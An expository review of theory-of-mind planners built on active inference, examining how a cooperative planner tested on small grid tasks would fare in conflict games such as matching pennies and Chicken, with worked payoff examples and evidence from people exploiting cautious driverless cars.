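# Planning with a theory of mind when agents' goals conflict

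## Background: modelling other minds, kinds of games and measures of success

A theory-of-mind planner is a computer program that models what another agent believes and wants, uses this to predict the agent's next move, and chooses its own move accordingly. (An agent is anything that observes and acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.) Researchers have built and tested such planners mostly for cooperation, where both sides do better if each knows what the other is about to do. But in many interactions the agents' goals conflict, as when buyers haggle with sellers or poker players try to win each other's money. Whether the planners still work in these cases depends partly on how they model other minds and partly on the kind of game being played.

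### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to another agent and use them to predict what it will do. The term comes from research on chimpanzees in the 1970s, but the best-known test is for children. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) acted out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

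The right answer is the basket. Sally wants the marble and did not see Anne move it, so she looks where she believes it is. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, check that the child has followed the story. Of 27 typically developing preschool children, with an average age of about four and a half, 23 gave the right answer in both of two trials. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children in the study failed, although they answered every control question correctly, and all sixteen pointed to where the marble really was. Any predictor that has no separate record of the other agent's beliefs can be expected to make this error, because it falls back on its own information.

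A child who can predict Sally's mistake can use the same ability to cause one, and can do either for a shared goal or a selfish one. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) asked four-year-olds to plant a false belief in someone else, either to win stickers for themselves alone or so that both would win. They did not test younger children, who typically cannot deceive others and need a lot of training before they use deception systematically to win a game.

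### Generative models and planners

For a program to do what the four-year-olds do, its designers have to write the reasoning down. One way is to give the program a generative model, an internal probabilistic account of how hidden states, actions and observations produce one another. Suppose a program watches Sally and assigns a probability of 0.9 to her having missed the move. Its model gives a 0.95 probability that she will look in the basket if she missed the move, and 0.05 if she saw it. The program can use the model forwards to predict that Sally will go to the basket with probability 0.86. It can also use the model backwards to infer what Sally believes, which it cannot observe, from what she does. If she goes to the box, the probability that she saw the move rises from 0.1 to about 0.68.

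*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) distinguishes an agent's generative model, which can be wrong, from the generative process, which is how the environment actually works. The gap between the two is wide when the environment contains another agent, because no model can reproduce a whole mind. In the paper's simulations, the focal agent, which holds the model and does the planning, represents the other agent's internal state as a single tendency somewhere between "cooperator" and "defector". The part of a generative model that predicts the other agent is called the opponent model, even when that agent is a partner.

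A planner is a procedure that looks ahead through possible actions and observations and picks the action with the best expected result, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Looking several steps ahead means repeating this calculation from every outcome, and the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable, so practical planners examine only some of them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) works with Monte Carlo tree search, a family of planners that simulate many continuations of a game and record which first moves turned out well. In a card game, the planner first has to generate a possible hand for the other player that fits all the observations so far.

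All planners for games need some assumption about how the other player will move. A simple planner might assume that the other player always finds the best move, or that it will keep doing what it has done most often. A theory-of-mind planner predicts the other player's moves from the beliefs and goals it attributes to that particular player.

### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any interaction in which each agent's outcome depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for one agent. In the tables below, the focal agent chooses the row, the other agent chooses the column, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell lists the focal agent's payoff first.

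In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Each agent secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The focal agent wins if the coins match, and the other agent wins if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-interest game, all agents gain and lose together. For example, two friends who have lost each other in town can each wait at the station or the café. They want to meet and do not care where.

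| Coordination game | Station | Café |
|---|---|---|
| **Station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Café** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most interactions are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent can cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates.

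| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game of Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who yields while the other keeps going loses face, but if neither yields, they crash.

| Chicken | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

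The two mixed-motive tables use the same four payoffs, with the lowest two swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does worst by cooperating when the other defects, whereas in Chicken the worst outcome is the crash. Because of this swap, predicting the other agent's move helps an agent choose its own in a single round of Chicken, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always best.

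### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other agent. In the coordination game, it is to go wherever the other agent is going. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is always to defect, which earns 5 rather than 3 if the other agent cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other agent defects. A planner that plays this game once therefore gains nothing from predicting the other agent's move. In Chicken, the best response depends on the prediction, since it is to dare if the other driver will yield and to yield if the other driver will dare.

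Strategies can also involve chance. If the other agent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, the focal agent's best response is to show heads every time, which earns 0.4 per round on average (0.7 won minus 0.3 lost).

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Matching pennies also has one, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability and average 0. The friends in town have two equilibria in which they always meet, either at the station or at the café, and a worse one in which each tosses a coin and they meet half the time. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields, and a third in which each dares with probability two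 thirds and averages about 1.67.

Having several equilibria is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that a strategy from one equilibrium of such a game still forms an equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another, so an agent can pick an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other player has in mind. In Chicken, however, if each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they like best, both dare and both get 0.

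The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the average payoff at equilibrium, which is 0 in matching pennies. An equilibrium strategy secures at least this value on average against any opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) derives this guarantee from the strategy being optimal against the worst possible opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far it falls short of the guarantee, measured as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes the same quantity as what a fully rational opponent can win above the value. Showing heads 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4, because an opponent who always shows tails wins 0.4 per round on average. Showing heads every time has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

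Ordinary planners have trouble with poker because good play, unlike in chess, requires randomness. Li and colleagues note that standard tree search excels in games where nothing is hidden and chance plays no part, but cannot minimise exploitability in games like poker.

### Three meanings of "effective"

Whether a planner is effective in conflict depends on what one measures. The most obvious measure is its payoff against a particular opponent. In matching pennies, always showing heads is the matching player's best response to an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, but no strategy is more exploitable. If the opponent notices and switches to tails, the planner goes from gaining an average of 0.4 per round to losing 1. Tossing a coin can't be exploited, but it wins nothing on average, even against someone who always shows heads.

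Test results against a fixed set of opponents can therefore overstate a planner's ability. Li and colleagues saw a risk that their candidate programs would specialise in exploiting the flaws of whichever opponent they trained against, so they replaced that opponent with the current champion each time progress against it levelled off.

The second measure is worst-case loss against any opponent. In two-player zero-sum games this is exploitability. In other games the closest equivalent is the security level, which is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It is 1 in both the prisoner's dilemma (by defecting) and Chicken (by yielding). How much weight this measure deserves depends on the game. In matching pennies, an opponent pushes the focal agent towards the worst case just by pursuing its own payoff. The friend waiting at the café does not, and a sensible guess about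 the friend's habits would do better than tossing a coin for a guaranteed 0.5.

Joint welfare, the third measure, is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. In a zero-sum game it is always 0, so it is no use for comparing strategies. In a common-interest game it rises and falls with the focal agent's own payoff. It is a separate consideration only in mixed-motive games, where it can conflict with the other two measures. For example, an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma does well on the first two measures. It earns 5 against an unconditional cooperator, the highest payoff in the game, and never earns less than 1, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. But two such agents earn a total of 2, while two cooperators would earn 6.

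Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that a learning program should earn close to the best-response payoff against a chosen class of opponents, at least its security level against all others, and a good payoff against a copy of itself. The last requirement is close to joint welfare, but a program can meet it and still exploit opponents that aren't copies of it.

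Their experiments show how much the measures differ in practice. In a tournament of many repeated games, a program called BullyMixed committed to the strategy that would earn it the most if the other player gave its best response. In Chicken, that means daring and waiting for the other player to yield. BullyMixed did well against opponents that adapted to it, but when each program played against its own copy, BullyMixed and a simpler version of the same idea finished near the bottom.

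Powers and Shoham also show that the phrase "a particular opponent" needs careful interpretation when a game repeats. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A learner that only counts tit-for-tat's past moves will conclude that defection is the best reply and end up with a payoff of 1 per round. A learner that models how tit-for-tat chooses its moves will cooperate and get 3. Both learners have seen the same moves, so the higher payoff comes from the model, and this is the strongest reason to want a theory of mind in a mixed-motive game.

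### The question

When the two friends try to find each other, both gain if either one's opponent model is accurate, so neither has any reason to hide where they are going. A planner built for cooperation can assume this and treat the other agent's behaviour as honest evidence of what that agent believes and wants.

When goals conflict, the planner can no longer make that assumption. In matching pennies, each player loses by being predictable. The other agent may randomise to hide its habits, or show heads for a while to create an expectation it can then exploit. It may also model the planner in return, work out that the planner expects heads, and show tails. In chicken, by contrast, a driver wants the other to expect them to dare, whether they actually plan to dare or to yield.

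In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) tested their planner only on cooperative tasks and left directly conflicting goals to future research. The open question is which parts of such a planner are still useful when the other agent has reasons to hide, to mislead or to plan against it, and which parts have to change.

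## How a cooperative theory-of-mind planner works

Pitliya and colleagues built their planner from two parts. One is a look-ahead method taken from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent perceives and acts by minimising a quantity called free energy. The other is a separate set of beliefs for each agent, so the focal agent can know something and represent that the other agent doesn't know it.

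### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy measures how badly an agent's generative model fits what the agent has already observed, and the agent lowers it by revising its beliefs. Expected free energy is a score for plans, and lower is better. In *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), a plan can get a low score by leading to observations the agent prefers (utility) or by teaching the agent something (information gain).

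Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities. An agent that wants apples has a model in which finding apples is very probable, and the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability in that model. Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states after the observation. Both quantities have the same units, so the agent needs no extra rule for when to explore.

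The agent then uses a softmax to convert the scores into probabilities of choosing each plan. It gives each plan a weight of *e* to the power of minus its score, then divides each weight by the total. If one plan scores −3 and another −1, the agent picks the first with probability 0.88. Many models multiply the scores by a precision, which sets how strongly the agent favours its best plan. A precision of 2 would raise the 0.88 to 0.98, and a precision of 0.5 would lower it to 0.73. The equations of Pitliya and colleagues have no such factor, which is equivalent to a precision of 1 for both agents.

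### Beliefs about future beliefs

The planner looks ahead using a method called sophisticated inference. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) took the name from economics, where sophistication means having beliefs about one's own or somebody else's beliefs. *Sophisticated Inference* deals with an agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs. An ordinary active inference agent works out what would happen if it took an action, while a sophisticated one also works out what it would then believe and what it would do next as a result.

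One example is a gambling machine with three arms. One side arm tends to win money and the other tends to lose it, but the player does not know which is which. The centre arm pays nothing but reveals the better side arm. A player who has pulled one side arm can't switch to the other.

Some invented numbers show what the extra step adds. Suppose that a win improves the score by 3 and a loss worsens it by 3, and that the good arm wins 90% of the time and the bad arm loses 90% of the time. For a player who doesn't know which side arm is good, either one has an expected utility of 0 and an information gain of about 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the centre arm. A player who looks one move ahead chooses the centre only for its information. A sophisticated player also sees that the information will lead to a good second move, which adds another 2.4 in expected utility. Over two moves, starting with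 the centre arm scores about −3.1 and committing to a side arm scores about −0.5, where lower scores are better.

Here both agents make the same first move, but the sophisticated one is more confident in it. They choose differently when some of the available information is useless. *Sophisticated inference on a Generalized T-Maze*, a demonstration from pymdp, the software library that Pitliya and colleagues used, has a maze with several cues, only one of which leads to a reward. The sophisticated agent goes to that cue, while the other cues distract the ordinary agent.

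The planner scores each action recursively, adding the action's own utility and information gain to the average score of the actions likely to follow it. Friston and colleagues prune the resulting tree by dropping actions and observations whose probability falls below a threshold, such as 1/16. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) cites a proof that the recursive method finds optimal plans over any finite number of steps, while ordinary active inference does so only for a single step. These plans are optimal under the planner's model, so they may not be optimal in reality if the model misrepresents another agent.

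### Earlier models with several agents

Most earlier active inference models of cooperation assumed that the agents shared a goal or had identical models of the world. In *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), two agents walk through a maze and have to press the same button, red or blue. Each one watches the other and treats a step towards the red button as evidence that red is the joint goal. The pair usually settled on a colour quickly. Without the information that each agent's position gave about the goal, the agents kept switching between colours and often failed.

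In a second simulation, only one agent, the leader, knew the right colour. The short route to either button ran through a central corridor, so a follower watching the leader take it could not tell which button it was heading for until near the end. The leader could take a longer route to show its goal sooner. The detour makes sense only if the follower will use that knowledge to help. If their goals conflicted, the leader would have reason to stay in the corridor and keep its goal hidden.

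*Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (Matsumura et al., 2024) presents a planner for mobile robots that uses the robot's own model to simulate the situation of others nearby. According to *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae et al., 2026), the robot can also choose actions that lower another agent's expected free energy, taking account of outcomes for others. In a third approach, agents communicate. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr et al., 2024) simulates three agents that broadcast their beliefs to one another, like birds keeping a joint lookout for predators. The agents have the same generative model because a message is useful only to a listener who can interpret it.

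Pitliya and colleagues object that real agents differ in experience, abilities and aims, and that communication avoids the hard problem of inferring what others believe from their behaviour alone. Their own planner needs neither a common goal nor messages between agents.

### Four sets of beliefs

The focal agent keeps four sets of beliefs. The table illustrates them with the story of Sally and Anne, with Anne as the focal agent at the moment Sally comes back.

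| Beliefs about | Example |
|---|---|
| The focal agent's own state | Anne is next to the box |
| The world | The marble is in the box |
| The other agent's own state | Sally is at the door |
| What the other agent believes about the world | Sally thinks the marble is in the basket |

All four are Anne's, and she may be wrong about any of them. "The world" here includes the other agent's location, so Anne's own position is part of Sally's world. The last row is the separate record of Sally's beliefs that the Sally–Anne test requires.

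Because the sets are separate, the planner can also combine them. It uses Sally's beliefs about the world to predict where she will look, and combines her location with Anne's beliefs to predict what Sally will find there.

### The tree search

For each time step that it looks ahead, the planner goes through five stages.

1. **The other agent's actions.** The planner gives each possible action of the other agent a probability, based on the beliefs and preferences it attributes to that agent. Sally will probably walk to the basket. The planner also works out how the action would change Sally's beliefs.
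2. **The focal agent's actions.** For each likely action of the other agent, the planner examines the focal agent's options. Before scoring them, it adjusts the focal agent's beliefs about the world to allow for what the other agent is about to do. The tree now has a branch for every pair of actions.
3. **The other agent's observations.** The planner predicts what the other agent will observe after each pair of actions. Anne knows that the basket is empty, so she expects Sally to find nothing and to stop believing that the marble is there.
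4. **The focal agent's observations.** The planner predicts what the focal agent itself will observe, and updates its beliefs about both agents.
5. **The backward pass.** Starting from the tips of the branches, the planner carries the scores back to the present. It weights them by the probabilities of the observations and of the other agent's actions, so that each of the focal agent's options ends up with a single score.

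To look another step ahead, the planner repeats the stages from the end of each branch. As in Friston and colleagues' method, it drops branches that are too improbable.

The prediction of the other agent affects the choice through the weighting in the backward pass. Suppose two agents are walking towards each other and the focal agent can go straight on or step around. Going straight on scores 10 (very bad) if the other agent does the same and 0 if it doesn't. Stepping around scores 1 in either case. If the planner gives the other agent a 90% chance of going straight on, the focal agent's average score for going straight on is 9, so stepping around is clearly better. If that chance is 5%, the average is 0.5, so going straight on is slightly better.

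The planner can also look several steps ahead and predict how the focal agent's current move will change what the other agent sees, and therefore what it believes and does. Anne could use this prediction to show Sally the box or to keep her away from it.

### Learning from a message that nobody sends

In the second stage, the planner has to adjust the focal agent's beliefs to allow for the other agent's action. Pitliya and colleagues do this with a method that Çatal and colleagues developed for agents that really do communicate. The planner doesn't simply copy the beliefs it attributes to the other agent, because the two sets would then no longer be separate.

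Çatal and colleagues studied groups of agents searching for an object. They first let the agents exchange their full beliefs and treat what they received as evidence. But full beliefs include prior opinions, which the agents may have in common. If two agents each think there is an 80% chance that the object is in a certain place, and each treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, both become 94% confident. After another exchange they are more than 99% confident, though neither has seen anything. Similarly, two simulated agents that could not move to gather new evidence became more and more convinced of an initial guess. In another simulation, four agents began with a strong but false belief about where the object was. All four eventually visited the place but still did not rule it out, because the others' beliefs outweighed what each had seen.

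Both problems disappeared when agents shared only what their latest observation had added to their beliefs. These agents found the object about as often as those that shared full beliefs, and more often than those that did not communicate.

In the theory-of-mind planner, the focal agent composes the other agent's message itself, since the other agent sends nothing. It does this by taking the belief it expects the other agent to have after acting and dividing out the belief it attributes to that agent now. For example, suppose the focal agent is 90% sure that a certain cell contains an apple, and thinks the other agent is 80% sure. It expects the other agent to go there and eat, after which the other agent would put the chance of an apple in that cell at 20%. The other agent's odds would have fallen from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, a factor of 16. The focal agent divides its own odds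 of 9 to 1 by 16, so its confidence drops from 90% to 36%.

The focal agent thus keeps its own starting point and adopts only the change. Because that change comes entirely from its model of the other agent, a mistake in the model can distort the focal agent's beliefs about the world as well as its prediction of the next move.

### Where each agent's preferences enter

In symbols, the score that the planner gives to a pair of actions is

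G = E[ −ln P(o | Cᶠ) − D( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) ] + E[ G′ ]

Here o is what the focal agent observes next, s is the hidden state from the focal agent's perspective, and Cᶠ is the focal agent's preferences. E is an average over what the planner expects to happen. The first term is small when the focal agent expects observations that it prefers. The second term measures how far an observation would move the focal agent's beliefs, from Q(s) before to Q(s | o) after, and subtracting it favors actions that teach the agent something. G′ is the same score for the next pair of actions, averaged over what both agents are likely to do and see.

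The other agent's preferences, Cᵒ, appear only in a second formula, which predicts that agent's actions. The planner uses Cᵒ to calculate an expected free energy for each possible action, as if the other agent were planning alone, and then applies a softmax to turn the results into probabilities.

Neither formula requires Cᶠ and Cᵒ to agree, so the agents need not share goals. In matching pennies, for example, the focal agent could prefer matching coins and the other agent different ones. The planner would still choose a move, though not necessarily a good one.

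The planner is therefore also not cooperative in its aims. It uses the other agent's preferences to predict that agent, and gains nothing when they are satisfied. The focal agent makes room for another agent because its own plan works out better that way. Albarracin and colleagues criticize earlier active inference models in general for predicting what another agent will do without giving that agent's outcomes any value.

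### Two tests on a small grid

Pitliya and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks, each on a three-by-three grid. In the baseline condition, a red agent and a purple agent both used sophisticated inference without theory of mind. In the other, red used the theory-of-mind planner and purple was unchanged. Each agent could always see the other's position.

In the first task, the agents start in opposite corners and want to swap places. They can move in any direction, including diagonally, or stay where they are. The shortest path runs through the central cell and takes two moves, while the shortest path that avoids it takes three. If both agents try to enter the same cell at once, they get stuck there for good. Their preferences reward reaching the target corner and heavily penalise leaving the grid, but neither reward nor penalise collisions. Both agents plan four steps ahead.

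In the baseline condition, each agent modelled the other as equally likely to make any legal move, and neither used the other's location in planning. Both headed for the centre and got stuck. With theory of mind, red predicted that purple would go through the centre and took a longer route around it, and both agents reached their corners.

In the second task, the agents look for food. Apples can grow in the top and bottom rows of the grid (the orchard cells) but not in the middle row. Both agents know there is an apple in the bottom-right corner, which is equally far from each of them, but they are uncertain about the other orchard cells. They can tell whether a cell contains an apple only when they are in it. New apples appear in orchard cells with a probability of 25% per time step, and only one agent can eat each apple. The agents plan two steps ahead.

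Without theory of mind, both agents went for the known apple and one got nothing. With theory of mind, red predicted that purple would take that apple and tried the bottom-left corner instead. Red found an apple there, so both agents ate.

### What the tests leave open

Both results come from illustrative runs, and Pitliya and colleagues call for statistics over many random seeds. This matters less for the swapping task, where nothing in the environment is random. In the foraging task, red was lucky that its corner had an apple. Whether it was right to go there depends partly on who would have won the known apple. According to the main text, chance decides when both agents arrive together, but according to the appendix, purple would get there first. Red loses nothing by looking elsewhere if purple is bound to win. If chance decides, red gives up an even chance at the known apple to look for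 one that may not be there, and only an average over many runs could show whether that is the better choice.

The baseline was also easy to beat. In the swapping task, a much simpler program that predicted the other agent would take the shortest path to its corner would have avoided the collision too. Neither task requires reasoning about a false belief. Each agent can see where the other is, and when red decides to leave the known apple to purple, the two still have identical information about where apples are. The tests therefore show the value of predicting another agent's move, but they don't show that the planner could predict Sally's mistake, which is the purpose of its fourth set of beliefs.

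Only red modelled the other agent. If purple had used the same planner in the foraging task, each might have expected the other to take the known apple, and both might have walked away from it. By contrast, *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents, each with a fixed order of theory of mind (the number of times beliefs are nested inside one another), and reported average results for the different pairings. Pitliya and colleagues' planner is limited to the first order, so it represents what the other agent believes but not what the other agent thinks the focal agent believes.

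The researchers also told red what purple wanted, and red's model of how purple made choices stayed fixed. They suggest that future versions should learn both from experience. Adding more agents would increase the computation exponentially.

Finally, the paper describes the agents' goals as "somewhat complementary". It leaves open whether the algorithm would still work in scenarios "where agents' objectives directly conflict", and how the generative models would have to change. In both tests, purple did the same thing whether or not red could predict it, and red was the one that took the longer path or left the known apple. Purple did not hide its intentions, and it had no model of red that it could use to exploit red's willingness to step aside.

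## What conflict does to the planner's choices

The three examples below pit a planner like this against a rival. They were worked out by hand and are not published experiments. The planner still chooses with a softmax. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples leave out information gain and use expected payoffs, so a higher score is better.

### Matching pennies and the price of precision

The planner wins if the coins match, and it predicts that its opponent will show heads with probability 0.7. Heads then has an expected payoff of 0.4 and tails −0.4. The planner plays heads 69% of the time at a precision of 1 and 96% of the time at a precision of 4.

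If the prediction is right, a planner with higher precision earns more. But an opponent with a copy of the planner's program can run it to see what the planner is likely to do. At any precision above zero, the planner is more likely to show heads than tails, so this opponent always shows tails.

| Precision | Planner plays heads | Payoff per round if the prediction is right | Payoff per round if the opponent simulates the planner |
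|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.15 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.37 | −0.92 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.40 | −1 |

The possible loss is always two and a half times the possible gain, and the precision sets the size of both. If the chance that the opponent is simulating the planner is below 2 in 7 (about 29%), the planner earns most on average by always playing heads. If the chance is higher, the planner does best on average by tossing a coin. A precision in between never earns the most on average, though it limits the worst case.

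The randomness of a softmax gives the planner little protection because it shrinks as the stakes rise. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling the precision, so a planner with its precision fixed at 1 becomes easier to predict when the payoffs are larger. It also becomes easier to predict when it is more confident in its own prediction. If the planner predicted heads with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, it would play heads 83% of the time at a precision of 1.

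Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to find out what the other will do. They proved that in a zero-sum game this option never hurts the player who has it. At any equilibrium, that player gets at least what the game would be worth to it without simulation, and the other player gets at most what the game would be worth to it.

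The planner's losses also depend on what the simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing, while one who can also predict the robot's random number generator wins every round. The losses in the table assume that the opponent knows only the planner's probabilities. If it could also foresee each random draw, it would win 1 per round at any precision, even if the planner chose by tossing a coin.

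A planner also does worse when it ignores its predictions altogether. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind tests for language models, describes a model that played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always chose rock. The model soon predicted rock correctly but kept playing all three moves about equally often. This equilibrium strategy averages a score of 0 against an opponent the model could have beaten almost every time.

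### The contested apple as a game of Chicken

In the foraging test of Pitliya and colleagues, the planner predicted that the other agent would go for the known apple, so it looked elsewhere. A small change to the rules turns this into a game of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. If both agents hold back, they share the apple and get 3 each. If only one rushes in, it gets 5 and the other gets scraps worth 1. If both rush in, they collide and get 0.

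The planner does better by holding back if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to rush. If it puts the chance at 90%, holding back has an expected payoff of 1.2, against 0.5 for rushing. If the planner holds back and the rival rushes, the planner gets 1 and the rival gets 5.

The rival doesn't have to be clever to win. It may have committed itself to rushing, or it may be unable to model other agents and so never consider giving way. Similarly, a simulated car in *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives way to pedestrians who seem to take less account of it. It slows down when it judges that a pedestrian is probably "level-0", roughly someone who will cross without regard to the car, and drives on when it judges that the pedestrian reasons one level further and will wait.

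Two planners that each expected the other to rush would both hold back and get 3 each. The total is 6 whether they share the apple or one of them takes it, so when the planner gives way, its rival gains exactly what the planner loses, and a test that measured only joint welfare would show no loss.

### How prediction can hurt the predictor

In Chicken, the planner might have ended up with the smaller share even without the ability to predict. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example, in which the row player can predict and this ability itself causes the harm.

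| Commitment game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But if the column player knows that the row player will foresee its move and respond to it, it can choose Right. The row player's best response is then Up, which gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. When predicting takes nothing from the row player's payoff, this outcome becomes a second equilibrium, worse for the row player than the first. If the row player receives extra payoff for predicting, it always predicts, and only the worse equilibrium remains. A theory-of-mind planner is in much the same position because its procedure always includes prediction.

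In Chicken, constant prediction removes both the equilibrium that favours the predictor and the one in which both players randomise. With the payoffs above, these would have given the planner 5 and about 1.67 respectively. Only the equilibrium in which it gets 1 remains. This result depends on the predictor always choosing its best response to the move it foresees, so it would not apply to a planner that sometimes carried out a threat even when this lowered its own payoff.

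Steven Brams calls a related effect the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams counts six in which omniscience can hurt the player who has it. The other player must know about the omniscience to have a reason to exploit it.

If being predicted is an advantage, agents have a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats they expect to work and give in to credible threats from others. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so before learning of the other's commitment, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches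 conflict between AI systems, shares the concern that credible commitments could lock several parties into incompatible demands. Commitment therefore helps only against an agent that learns of it while still free to respond.

### When to give way

In a single encounter with a rival that is certain to rush, holding back is the right choice because it yields 1 rather than 0, whether the rival is stubborn, committed or oblivious.

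When the same agents meet repeatedly, a planner can gain by refusing to give way to a rushing rival. Over ten encounters, a planner that always gives way earns 10. If it rushes too, it earns nothing until the rival backs down, then 5 per encounter. Rushing is therefore better if the rival backs down after seven collisions or fewer. A rival that learns from collisions may back down in time, but against one that can't learn, the planner would collide ten times and earn nothing. A planner that looks only two to four steps ahead, as in the grid tests, could not account for most of this benefit even if its model of the rival allowed for learning.

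The planner also has to know what the rival wants. Until the last moment, an agent that would rather collide than lose the apple looks just like one that is bluffing. If 60% of rivals are determined and the rest would back off, rushing is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1.8. A bluffer therefore gains if it can make the planner believe there is more than a two-thirds chance that it is determined. Pitliya and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the planner the other agent's preferences.

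### Cautious cars and pushy pedestrians

Automated cars provide some evidence of what happens to agents that reliably give way. They put other road users in the position of the apple-grabbing rival, though the cars are not necessarily theory-of-mind planners. Adam Millard-Ball's model of crosswalks, summarised by UC Santa Cruz, suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around risk-averse cars. This would delay passengers, though Millard-Ball thinks it could also encourage neighbourhoods designed for walking.

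*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested how people treat an artificial partner they expect to cooperate. In a one-shot game of Chicken for small sums of money, 69% of participants cooperated (the equivalent of holding back) with a human partner and 56% with an AI. They expected about the same cooperation from both. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with an AI.

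Participants seem to have defected in Chicken because it paid, and to have had fewer scruples about it when the partner was an AI. A desire to beat the machine doesn't seem to explain their choices, because they cooperated about as often with AI as with humans in another game, where defecting against a cooperative partner would have put them ahead of the partner but reduced their own earnings. The effect may vary with culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that participants in Japan, who played two of the other games, cooperated as much with AI as with people.

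Anecdotal reports about driverless taxis fit the same pattern. *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* (InsideEVs) quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows the driverless taxi will wait. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that a Waymo product manager told the Wall Street Journal that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for expanding in San Francisco.

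A less drastic alternative to commitment is to give way most of the time and rush occasionally. But in the apple game, where a collision does little harm, the planner would have to rush more than two-thirds of the time before a rival that knew this would prefer to hold back. If each agent lost 100 in a collision, a 2% chance of rushing would be enough. This works only if the rival understands the risk. If the rival rushes regardless, the same 2% would lower the planner's average payoff from 1 to about −1.

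Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this approach with a real vehicle. Their controller treats each encounter as a series of small games in which the car and the pedestrian choose to go fast or slow. At equilibrium, both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflict situations.

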